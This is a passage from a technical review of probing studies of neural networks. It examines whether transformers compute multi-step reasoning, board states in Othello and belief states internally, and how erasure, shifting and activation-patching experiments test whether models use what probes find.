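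*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) studies depth on a simpler task, in which the model follows a fixed number of links from a given point. A transformer with 3 layers solved all the 3-step problems but only 46.1 per cent of the 4-step problems and 25.1 per cent of the 5-step problems. In the paper's theory, a model with $L$ layers starts to need the facts in a favourable order when a problem has $2^{L-1}$ steps, which is 4 steps for 3 layers. By the same formula, 4 layers should be enough for 7 steps with the facts in any order. The 4-layer iGSM model probably struggled for additional reasons, such as quantities with several inputs and the need to interpret English names.

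### Does the model "already know"?

Ye and colleagues write that the model "already knows the full list of necessary parameters" before it starts its solution. Whether their evidence supports this depends on what counts as knowing. *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives the example of a prime number that someone can describe exactly but might not feel they know, because they would still have to search for it. Similarly, the text of an iGSM problem always determines which quantities are necessary, so the claim should be judged by how much work remains to identify them when the question ends.

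In V-probing, the appended name passes through all the layers of the frozen model, which can also attend to the problem and the question. The model might therefore compute whether a quantity is necessary only when it processes the name. Under the definition of usable information from Xu, Zhao and colleagues, the permitted predictors include the trained model itself.

This concern is especially serious for the finding about unneeded dependencies. When the question comes last, the model learns during training to trace what a quantity depends on when that quantity's name appears after the problem. The dependency probe also puts a quantity's name after the problem, so a high score could mean that the model treats the name much like a question, without having worked out any of its dependencies in advance.

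The random-network baseline tests whether the classifier and the changed embeddings could have learned the task with any transformer between them. That possibility is worth excluding, because *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* finds that a frozen random transformer can perform tasks such as modular arithmetic when only its input and output embeddings are trained. But the baseline cannot show whether the model had stored the property beforehand or computes it on request. A random network has no learned procedure for tracing dependencies, so both kinds of model would beat it equally easily.

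The error analysis is also consistent with both explanations. If the model uses one faulty procedure to choose its next line and to process the probe's question, it will make errors on the same quantities in both tasks. The pattern across layers doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. At each layer, attention at the appended name can use only what earlier positions held after the previous layer, so distant quantities would become readable at later layers whether the model traced the dependencies at the question or at the appended name.

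An ordinary linear probe could test this if researchers trained a model on a version of iGSM with a fixed set of, say, 20 quantities. The probe would read the hidden state at the end of the question, with no name appended, and have one output for each quantity. High accuracy, well above that on an untrained network, would show that the model had the list before any name was appended. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the model might spread the list over several positions or encode it nonlinearly.

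Another option is to keep V-probing but stop the appended name from attending to the sentences of the problem. If the necessity probe still succeeded, the model must have gathered the relevant information by the time it finished reading the question. Neither experiment would show that the model chooses its first line from the list. Showing that would require changing the hidden states and observing what the model writes, and Ye and colleagues report no such experiment.

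### Reasoning with and without written steps

How much a model can work out without writing also depends on where the facts are. In iGSM, they are all in the problem. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers that had to combine facts about 1,000 invented entities, stored in the models' parameters. For a tenth of the entities, the training text contained the individual facts but no questions that combined them.

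Some questions about these entities required two successive lookups, such as finding the city where someone's employer is based. Models trained to answer directly got all of these wrong, while models trained to write the intermediate result first got them all right. When ranking three entities by an attribute, the direct models scored 18 per cent and the models that wrote out steps scored 92 per cent. Early in training, the models that wrote out steps often gave correct answers after skipping or contradicting those steps. A correct answer below a written solution therefore does not prove that the model got it from that solution.

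Probing studies of larger models find similar limits on hidden reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examines Qwen3 language models on 12 tasks, three of them generated by a program. On tasks such as finding the parity of a sequence, the models did barely better than chance when they had to answer immediately, so they probably did not have the answer before they started writing. The study trains a separate rank-256 probe for each layer, on at most 4,000 problems per task. Probes this large can learn much more by themselves than a rank-8 change can, so controls are especially important.

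The training objective may also affect whether a model plans backwards from its goal. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that training models to predict several future tokens at once worked better than ordinary next-token training for finding paths through generated graphs and for arithmetic and logic puzzles. They also proved that this method teaches a simplified two-layer transformer to reason in reverse on star-shaped graphs. The model first attends to the end of the path and then traces the earlier nodes back from there. Ye and colleagues' models seem to have learned to trace dependencies back from the question with next-token training alone. However, those models had an essentially unlimited supply of problems, and Ye and colleagues limit their conclusion about backward reasoning to school-level maths with abundant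 data.

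## Do models track the hidden state of the process behind their data?

Many sequences come from a process that has a state at each moment, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. The state sums up everything about the past that affects what can happen next. The training text may never show this state, which is different from the model's own hidden states. A model that predicts the sequences well might track the state, or it might use something simpler.

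### A transformer that learns Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out the colours of the discs requires following the whole game.

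In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT on such lists. Each token names one of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. The model, Othello-GPT, learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and never saw a board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

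They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4 per cent of the time, not much better than their 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with more than 25 per cent on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a nonlinear probe might itself have computed the board.

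Li and colleagues found stronger evidence by intervening on the model. They adjusted the hidden state at the latest move until the probe decoded a different disc on one square, and repeated the adjustment in each later layer. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the altered board with the model's top $N$ predictions and counted the wrong and missing moves. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the hidden states alone. On boards that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06 compared with 2.59. No training game had led to such a board, yet the model's predictions closely matched the moves that the rules would allow there.

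### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the same model does encode the board linearly. They replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine", for discs of the player about to move, and "yours", for discs of the opponent. In the best layer for each probe, the accuracies were:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
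|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Guessing the most common colour for each square at each point in the game would score 61.8 per cent. Nanda and colleagues also report a score of about 35 per cent for an untrained network, but this is a poor baseline because a probe that always answered "empty" would do better.

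Linear probes did poorly with the old labels because they cannot multiply two signs, as in LEGO. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc is mine (it belongs to the player about to move) and −1 if it is yours, and let $p$ be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then $c = mp$, with +1 for black. A linear probe given $m$ and $p$ can identify empty squares but can only match chance on the colour of the others. With 53 per cent of squares empty, it would be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 per cent of the time, close to the 75 per cent observed.

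The linear code also made the board easy to edit. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the hidden state in every layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73.

A probe's success therefore depends on the choice of labels. The original linear probes showed only that the model does not store colours linearly. People naturally describe discs by colour, but "mine" and "yours" suit the prediction task better because the same rule for legal moves then applies to both players.

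The basic finding has held up in other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples. However, according to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), even a one-layer transformer encodes the board linearly, but only deeper ones use that encoding for their predictions.

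### Many local rules

Othello-GPT has to work out the current board from many earlier moves at once. Nanda and colleagues explain that it cannot update the board after each move, as a person would, because that would take a layer for each move, and it has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves.

OthelloGPT may track the board with a large collection of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites an example that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. One neuron responds when the opponent has just played A4 with discs on B4 and C4, and it then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right, since a disc on A4 can trap those on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the rule doesn't depend on who owned the discs before, so other parts of the model have to correct it when it is wrong.

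Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. They fitted each neuron with a decision tree that predicts its activation after at most four tests, such as whether a certain square is empty. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern of discs that makes a particular move legal. When Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76 per cent of positions where a different pattern did. These figures exclude the squares next to the centre, where the difference was smaller. The neurons evidently do what the trees describe, but the model can usually find the move without them.

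Most of the neurons that fit a tree are in layers 5 and 6, which select moves using the board that earlier layers have computed. There is less evidence that local rules compute the board itself. Singh and colleagues also cite Maar (2025) on circuits that their trees cannot describe, which carry changes of ownership from move to move.

The model does not always work out the whole board before it chooses moves. From about the thirtieth move onwards, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board. Late in the game there are few empty squares, and many of them are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough to find them. But editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, leaving only 0.112 errors on average. The model seems to combine this representation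 with quicker methods.

A model that works out the board with piecemeal rules can still store the results in a common format. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained each model on a mix of standard Othello and a variant. In one variant, only the outermost two trapped discs change colour. Directions from a probe trained on one game could edit the model's board in the other game almost as well as directions from that game's own probe. In another experiment, the second game was Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The model learned the same kind of board for both sets of names, but in a rotated form. The two sets of probe directions had a similarity of only 0.03, but rotating one set to match the other raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated in the same way.

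### Beliefs about an uncertain state

The moves in Othello determine the state of the board. In many other processes, the visible sequence leaves the state uncertain, and the best possible predictor has to track a probability for each possible state. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

Suppose a machine is in state A or state B. At each step it emits a signal, "a" or "b", which matches its state with probability 0.8. It then stays in its state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. An observer who knows these numbers but not the state starts with a probability of 0.5 for A. After one "a", the probability becomes

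$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80.$$

The machine may then switch, which lowers it to 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second "a" raises it to

$$\frac{0.74 \times 0.8}{0.74 \times 0.8 + 0.26 \times 0.2} \approx 0.92.$$

If the second signal were "b", the probability would fall to about 0.42. This is below 0.5 because the older signal counts for less.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write one signal and the possible switch after it as a single update:

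$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the list of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a machine in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1. For "a" in the example, the rows of $T$ are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18), which take (0.5, 0.5) directly to (0.74, 0.26).

Researchers can calculate the belief after every possible sequence from the process alone, before they train a model. Shai and colleagues did this for Mess3, a process with three states and three tokens. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state, and together the points form a fractal. They trained a transformer on sequences from the process and fitted a linear regression from its 64-dimensional final hidden states to the beliefs. The regression reproduced the fractal,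 with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

The fractal appeared gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture alone. A regression fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, which shows that it could not produce the fractal from arbitrary data.

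But Mess3 is a fairly easy test, because distances between its beliefs closely match distances between the next-token probabilities. In the two-state example, too, the next signal is "a" with probability $0.2 + 0.6b$, where $b$ is the current probability of A, so any model that predicts the signal correctly must encode the belief in some form.

A second process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle began can have 36 different beliefs about its hidden state, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the model's representations of these beliefs matched distances between the beliefs themselves with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token probabilities with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The model had kept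 distinctions between beliefs that would matter only for later tokens.

However, the regression found this geometry only when it read the hidden states from all the layers together, which no component of the model can do. The result therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it as a belief. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the model performs the updates. They also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts this process perfectly without a linear belief geometry, so good prediction does not require one. The processes they studied had at most five states.

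*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that recurrent networks develop the same geometry, and interprets attention as building this geometry by moving information within the space of beliefs. In follow-up work from 2026, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on data from several independent processes at once. The models represented beliefs about each process separately, in nearly perpendicular directions.

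Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested the idea on text closer to English. A language model generated ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its hidden states in one of eight directions. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text. A linear probe of this transformer explained 49 per cent of the variation in an ideal observer's beliefs. The probe identified the current direction correctly 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for the ideal observer.

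A control model was trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. On the same test documents, it reached 41 per cent, compared with 49 for the original model. Most of the fit therefore comes from learning how each direction affects the text, and only a little from learning the order of the ring. The two models did equally well before the first change of direction in a document, because the order of the ring cannot help until then.

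### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that legal predictions are weak evidence of a correct world model. They imagine a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

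They propose two tests. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should recognise continuations that are legal after one and illegal after the other. They applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan, and to Li and colleagues' two Othello models, one trained on random games and the other on tournament games. The table adds the legal-move and probe results from the original Othello experiments:

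| Training data | Legal top predictions | Probe accuracy | Same state, same continuations | Recognises different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes with simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello, tournament games | 94.8% | 90.6% | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 98.3% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

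The probes for Manhattan are linear and name the current intersection, while those for Othello are nonlinear and name the contents of each square.

The model trained on shortest routes found a valid route 99 per cent of the time. When each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced with a random legal one, this fell to 69 per cent, and with a 10 per cent chance it fell to 8 per cent. The model trained on random walks performed well at both rates. The Othello models differed in the same way. With a 10 per cent chance of a random legal move, the model trained on tournament games completed only 5 per cent of games legally, compared with 97 per cent for the model trained on random games.

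The test for equal states is strict. A pair of sequences fails if any of 30 continuations sampled after one sequence contains a turn to which the model gives a probability below 1 per cent after the other. If each continuation had 50 turns, and each turn had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of falling below that threshold, about half of all pairs would fail. But the errors do not seem to be isolated. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, and it contained impossible streets that pass over others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

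### Does the state help with a new task?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) went further in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by testing whether a trained model uses the state when it learns something new. For Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model further on a few examples, and looked at its predictions for other games. A model that relies on the board should predict the same label for two games that reach the same board, and often different labels for different boards.

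Their Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer that started from random parameters scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning Othello had therefore not made the model rely more on the board. Models tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained another kind of network to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but left the set of legal moves unchanged.

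They also trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The formulas were nonsensical and differed between samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had access to the true state.

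*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to the input format. The orbit model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens with initially unrelated embeddings. A model needs accurate distances to calculate gravity, but this one never fully learned which tokens stand for neighbouring positions. A linear probe recovered coordinates from their embeddings with an $R^2$ of only 0.86.

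Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a simpler version of the task, giving them the coordinates as ordinary numbers with some noise added during training. Linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly from a model given 100 past positions, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but recovered the force less precisely, at about 0.9. For a model given only two positions, the $R^2$ was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The model with the longer history also predicted better. The probe results alone do not show that either model would use this information on a new task.

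The ellipse is a perfectly good summary of an orbit, even though the simulator calculated the planet's motion from the law of gravity. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, found a similar substitution in sequences of numbers. If each number is the sum of the previous three,

$$q_t = q_{t-1} + q_{t-2} + q_{t-3},$$

then subtracting the same equation for $q_{t-1}$ gives

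$$q_t = 2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}.$$

The second rule needs only two earlier numbers, but it cannot predict the first number that the original rule can predict. With rules like these, transformers readily learned the shorter second rule and struggled to learn the original. Increasing the penalty for errors on that first prediction by a factor of 40 made them learn the original.

### How both kinds of result can hold

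The training data explains much of the conflict. The famous Othello results come from the model trained on random games, and that model also passes the 2024 coherence tests. Random games and random walks reach many unusual states, so a model needs a method that works in all of them. Tournament players and taxi drivers keep to a small range of sensible choices, and a model can predict these well even if its method fails in other states.

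A probe can also score highly on individual squares and still often get the whole board wrong. If Nanda and colleagues' probe were right about each square 99.6 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 64 squares right on only $0.996^{64}$, or about 77 per cent, of boards. Errors probably cluster, which would make the real figure higher. But a single wrong square that matters many moves later can make a model fail a coherence test, even though it barely lowers the average accuracy over squares.

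The poor results on new tasks are harder to reconcile with the successful edits. Vafa and colleagues trained new models for these tests, and their Othello transformer may have been weaker than Othello-GPT, since they give its share of legal predictions as about 90 per cent in one place and nearly 100 per cent in another. The tests also measure different things, because editing the board shows that the model uses it to choose the next move, while further training shows which of the model's many features are easiest to use for a new task. The set of legal moves is an obvious candidate, since the last layers exist to produce it. In Shai and colleagues' process with the third bit, the final layer likewise no longer distinguished between beliefs that lead to the same prediction of the next token.

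If this explanation is right, a new output attached to a middle layer of Othello-GPT, where a linear probe can read the board, should generalise by board much better than one attached to the last layer. If it does no better, the board would seem useful to the model only for predicting moves.

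## Does the model use what a probe finds?

When researchers edited the board in Othello-GPT's hidden states, its predicted moves changed to match, which is good evidence that the model uses the board. Most probing studies have no such evidence, and a trained network can carry a lot of information that never affects its output.

### Information that plays no part in the output

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) introduces a task in which one property is irrelevant by design. A recurrent network, rather than a transformer, is given a pair of strings and has to decide whether both begin with the same letter, `a` or `b`. Half of the strings also contain a `c` at a random later position. The `c` doesn't help with the task, but a probe could tell from the hidden states whether a string contained one, with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained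 less information about the `c`, which suggests that training puts little pressure on a large network to discard information the task doesn't require.

They found something similar in networks trained to judge whether one English sentence follows from another. Some were trained only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help them. A probe for tense scored 82.8 per cent on one of these networks and 82.9 per cent on the same kind of network trained on mixed tenses. Most of the information about tense came from pretrained word embeddings. When the embeddings started out random, both scores fell to about 63 per cent.

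A probe can also succeed by reading a property other than the one it was trained to find. The subject and the noun nearest the verb differ in number in "The keys to the cabinet", but they match in most English sentences. If they matched in 90 per cent of a probe's data, a probe for the nearest noun's number could score 90 per cent by reading the subject's number instead. Changing the hidden states along that probe's direction would then change the verb, and the model would wrongly seem to rely on the nearest noun. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives a related example, in which a probe for grammatical categories may instead be identifying particular words.

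The layer being probed also matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the hidden states at the objects' positions, but replacing those states did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the states at the same positions changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. A low probe score therefore does not prove that a hidden state is unimportant.

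### Erasing a property

One causal test is to remove a property from the hidden states and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by training a linear probe and deleting the directions it uses. For a single direction $w$, the hidden state $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

They then trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its directions as well, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

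They applied this to the last layer of BERT, directly before the model predicts a word. Without any deletion, BERT got 94 per cent of words right.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words right after erasing the property | Words right after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
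| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property harmed the model. Probes could easily read phrase boundaries, but erasing them did no harm, perhaps because BERT uses them only in earlier layers.

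In this test, however, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, accuracy was 57.7 per cent before anything was erased. Erasing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 points for erasing random directions. Phrase boundaries may therefore matter slightly when the model has to predict a masked word.

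The large effects at the top of the table have a different problem. BERT's hidden states have only 768 entries, so deleting 738 directions leaves very little of anything. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and found that random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion in two of them. They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, the difference between the average hidden state with that label and the average without it. LEACE comes with a proof that no linear information about the property remains. Each cell gives the percentage of words right after targeted and after random deletion:

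| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

BERT's predictions seem to depend on grammar, but much less than the original study suggested. Erasing grammatical relations lowered its accuracy by 87 points in that study, but by 7 to 15 points with gentler methods.

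### Shifting a property to another value

Instead of erasing a property, researchers can move a hidden state across the probe's boundary, so that the probe reads a singular noun as plural. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". They intervened on the number of the subject. To check the result, they trained separate probes on sentences in which the numbers of the two nouns were unrelated. These probes measured how completely the subject's number had changed and how well the number of the other noun had survived. In the last layer, the scores were:

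| Method | Change to the subject's number | Preservation of the other noun's number | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear erasure (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Linear shift (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Nonlinear shift (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The linear shift uses the same probes as the linear erasure. BERT normally chose the right verb in 98.6 per cent of cases, but at most strengths the linear shift made it choose the wrong one almost every time. Nonlinear shifts worked better in layers 1 to 9, and no method was reliable in every layer. Even the best method in the table disturbed the other noun, so some of its effect on the verb could in principle come from that disturbance.

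The comparison may be somewhat biased against erasure. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a normal sentence, but every English noun is singular or plural, so erasing number produces hidden states unlike any the checking probes were trained on. Canby and colleagues think this explains much of erasure's low score.

A shift can also show that a readable direction has little influence. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in four language models, linear methods could recover the broader concept a word belongs to. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, the same directions only weakly affected the predicted words.

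*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for true and false statements in a Gemma model. It splits the hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each state with a few active features out of many. The features that contributed most to the probe overlapped by only about 12 per cent with those that most affected the model's answer. Switching off features from both groups flipped up to 27 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for features important only to the probe and 1 per cent for random ones.

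### Swapping a value between inputs

Activation patching takes the new value from a real input. A researcher could run a model on a sentence about "the boys", save a hidden state, and insert it at the same place in a run on a sentence about "the boy". This guarantees that the inserted state is one the model produces naturally, but it also carries over everything else that differs between the sentences. To transfer only one property, researchers swap the state along a single direction $v$ of length 1:

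$$h' = h + \big(v \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h)\big)\, v.$$

The result is a mixture of two states and may be one that the model never produces. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input $x$ to its output. The first neuron holds $x$ but has no connection to the output. The second is always 0 but connects to the output with a weight of 2. The third holds $x$ and connects to the output with a weight of 1, so it alone produces the output.

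We now swap along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, $v = (1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2}, 0)$, with 1 as the input and 5 as the source. The first neuron rises from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2. The output becomes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, as it would if the swap had changed the value that the network uses. But the swap used a difference in the first neuron, which has no influence on the output, to activate the second. Swapping both neurons completely would leave the output at 1, because the second neuron is 0 for every input.

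Researchers can check a suspicious result by swapping the whole state at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an example from GPT-2, which had to choose the right name to complete a sentence. Swapping one misleading direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while swapping the whole MLP activation increased it by 8 per cent. The check is not decisive, because a direction that passed other tests also had a larger effect than the whole state.

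*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports disagreement over how often this happens. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push hidden states outside their natural range. This is harmless if later layers respond as usual, but misleading if it triggers a pathway that is normally inactive.

### A changed generator as a baseline

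Researchers can also change the rules that generate the latent variables in synthetic data. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) uses such changes to separate what a language model represents from what the probe itself has learned. Control tasks with random labels separate the two only imperfectly. Jin and Rinard write the data generator as a structural causal model, a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others.

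Their generator moves a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. A program consists of 6 to 10 actions, such as "move" or "turn left", and each action changes the state of the grid:

$$s_i = f(s_{i-1}, p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the $i$-th action. The training text gives the first grid, the last grid and the program, but none of the grids in between. Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on a million examples, and it then wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new pairs of grids. They trained probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each action. For probing, they replaced the last grid in the input with a copy of the first, so that the text did not reveal where the program led.

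In the changed generator, "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward, and "move" turns it right. A probe that works out the robot's path by itself should do equally well with either set of rules, because they are equally hard. A language model trained on the original rules should help the probe more with the original path than with the changed one.

Let $\mathrm{acc}(M, M')$ be the probe's accuracy when the language model's training text comes from generator $M$ and the probe's labels come from generator $M'$. The most direct measure of what the language model contributes is

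$$\mathrm{acc}(M,M) - \mathrm{acc}(M',M),$$

but this requires training a second language model on the changed rules. Jin and Rinard instead calculate

$$\mathrm{acc}(M,M) - \mathrm{acc}(M,M'),$$

which requires only a second probe. If $\mathrm{acc}(M,M') \ge \mathrm{acc}(M',M)$, this difference cannot be larger than the direct measure, so a positive result is safe. They also require $\mathrm{acc}(M',M') \ge \mathrm{acc}(M,M)$, which makes the conclusion hold whichever generator trains the language model.

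They consider both conditions obvious because the generators differ only in the names of the actions. For the first condition, this argument holds exactly only if the change swaps two actions, since reversing a swap gives the same swap, but reversing a rotation of three actions gives a different rotation. The gap probably doesn't matter, because swapping only "move" and "turn left" gave nearly identical results.

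| Grids | Probe | Accuracy with the original rules | Advantage over the changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6–10 actions | One hidden layer | 48% | 12 points |
| After 6–10 actions | Two hidden layers | 51% | 15 points |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 actions | One hidden layer | 52% | 4 points |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 actions | Two hidden layers | 58% | 7 points |

The training text includes the final grids of programs with 6 to 10 actions, but never the results of shorter or longer programs. The comparison suggests that the model represents these unseen cases less well than the seen ones, while accuracy alone would suggest the opposite. The comparison also shows that probes can achieve most of their accuracy even for rules the language model never encountered. The advantage was positive for linear probes as well.

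When Jin and Rinard swapped "turn left" and "turn right" instead, the advantage was about zero. This swap mostly mirrors the robot's path. A probe that can read the path can probably mirror it too, so an advantage of zero is not evidence that the model lacks the information.

The method tests how the training data shaped the hidden states, so it cannot show that the model uses those states to write its programs. The probes also take as input an average of the hidden states over all layers, which no component of the model receives. Outside synthetic data, a suitable baseline is often impossible to define. For example, Jin and Rinard ask what English text would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

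### Probes that don't predict performance

If syntax probes measured how well a model handles grammar, models with higher probe scores should make fewer grammatical mistakes. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 transformers with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover the links between words in a sentence. They measured performance with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs, by checking whether each model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

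None of the probes significantly predicted overall performance. The best one explained about 5 per cent of the variation between models (p = 0.117). Probe results significantly predicted performance on only one of the 13 grammatical phenomena, agreement between words such as "himself" and the nouns they refer to. Even this may be a coincidence, because a control probe for word meaning correlated strongly with performance on irregular word forms, which have little to do with meaning.

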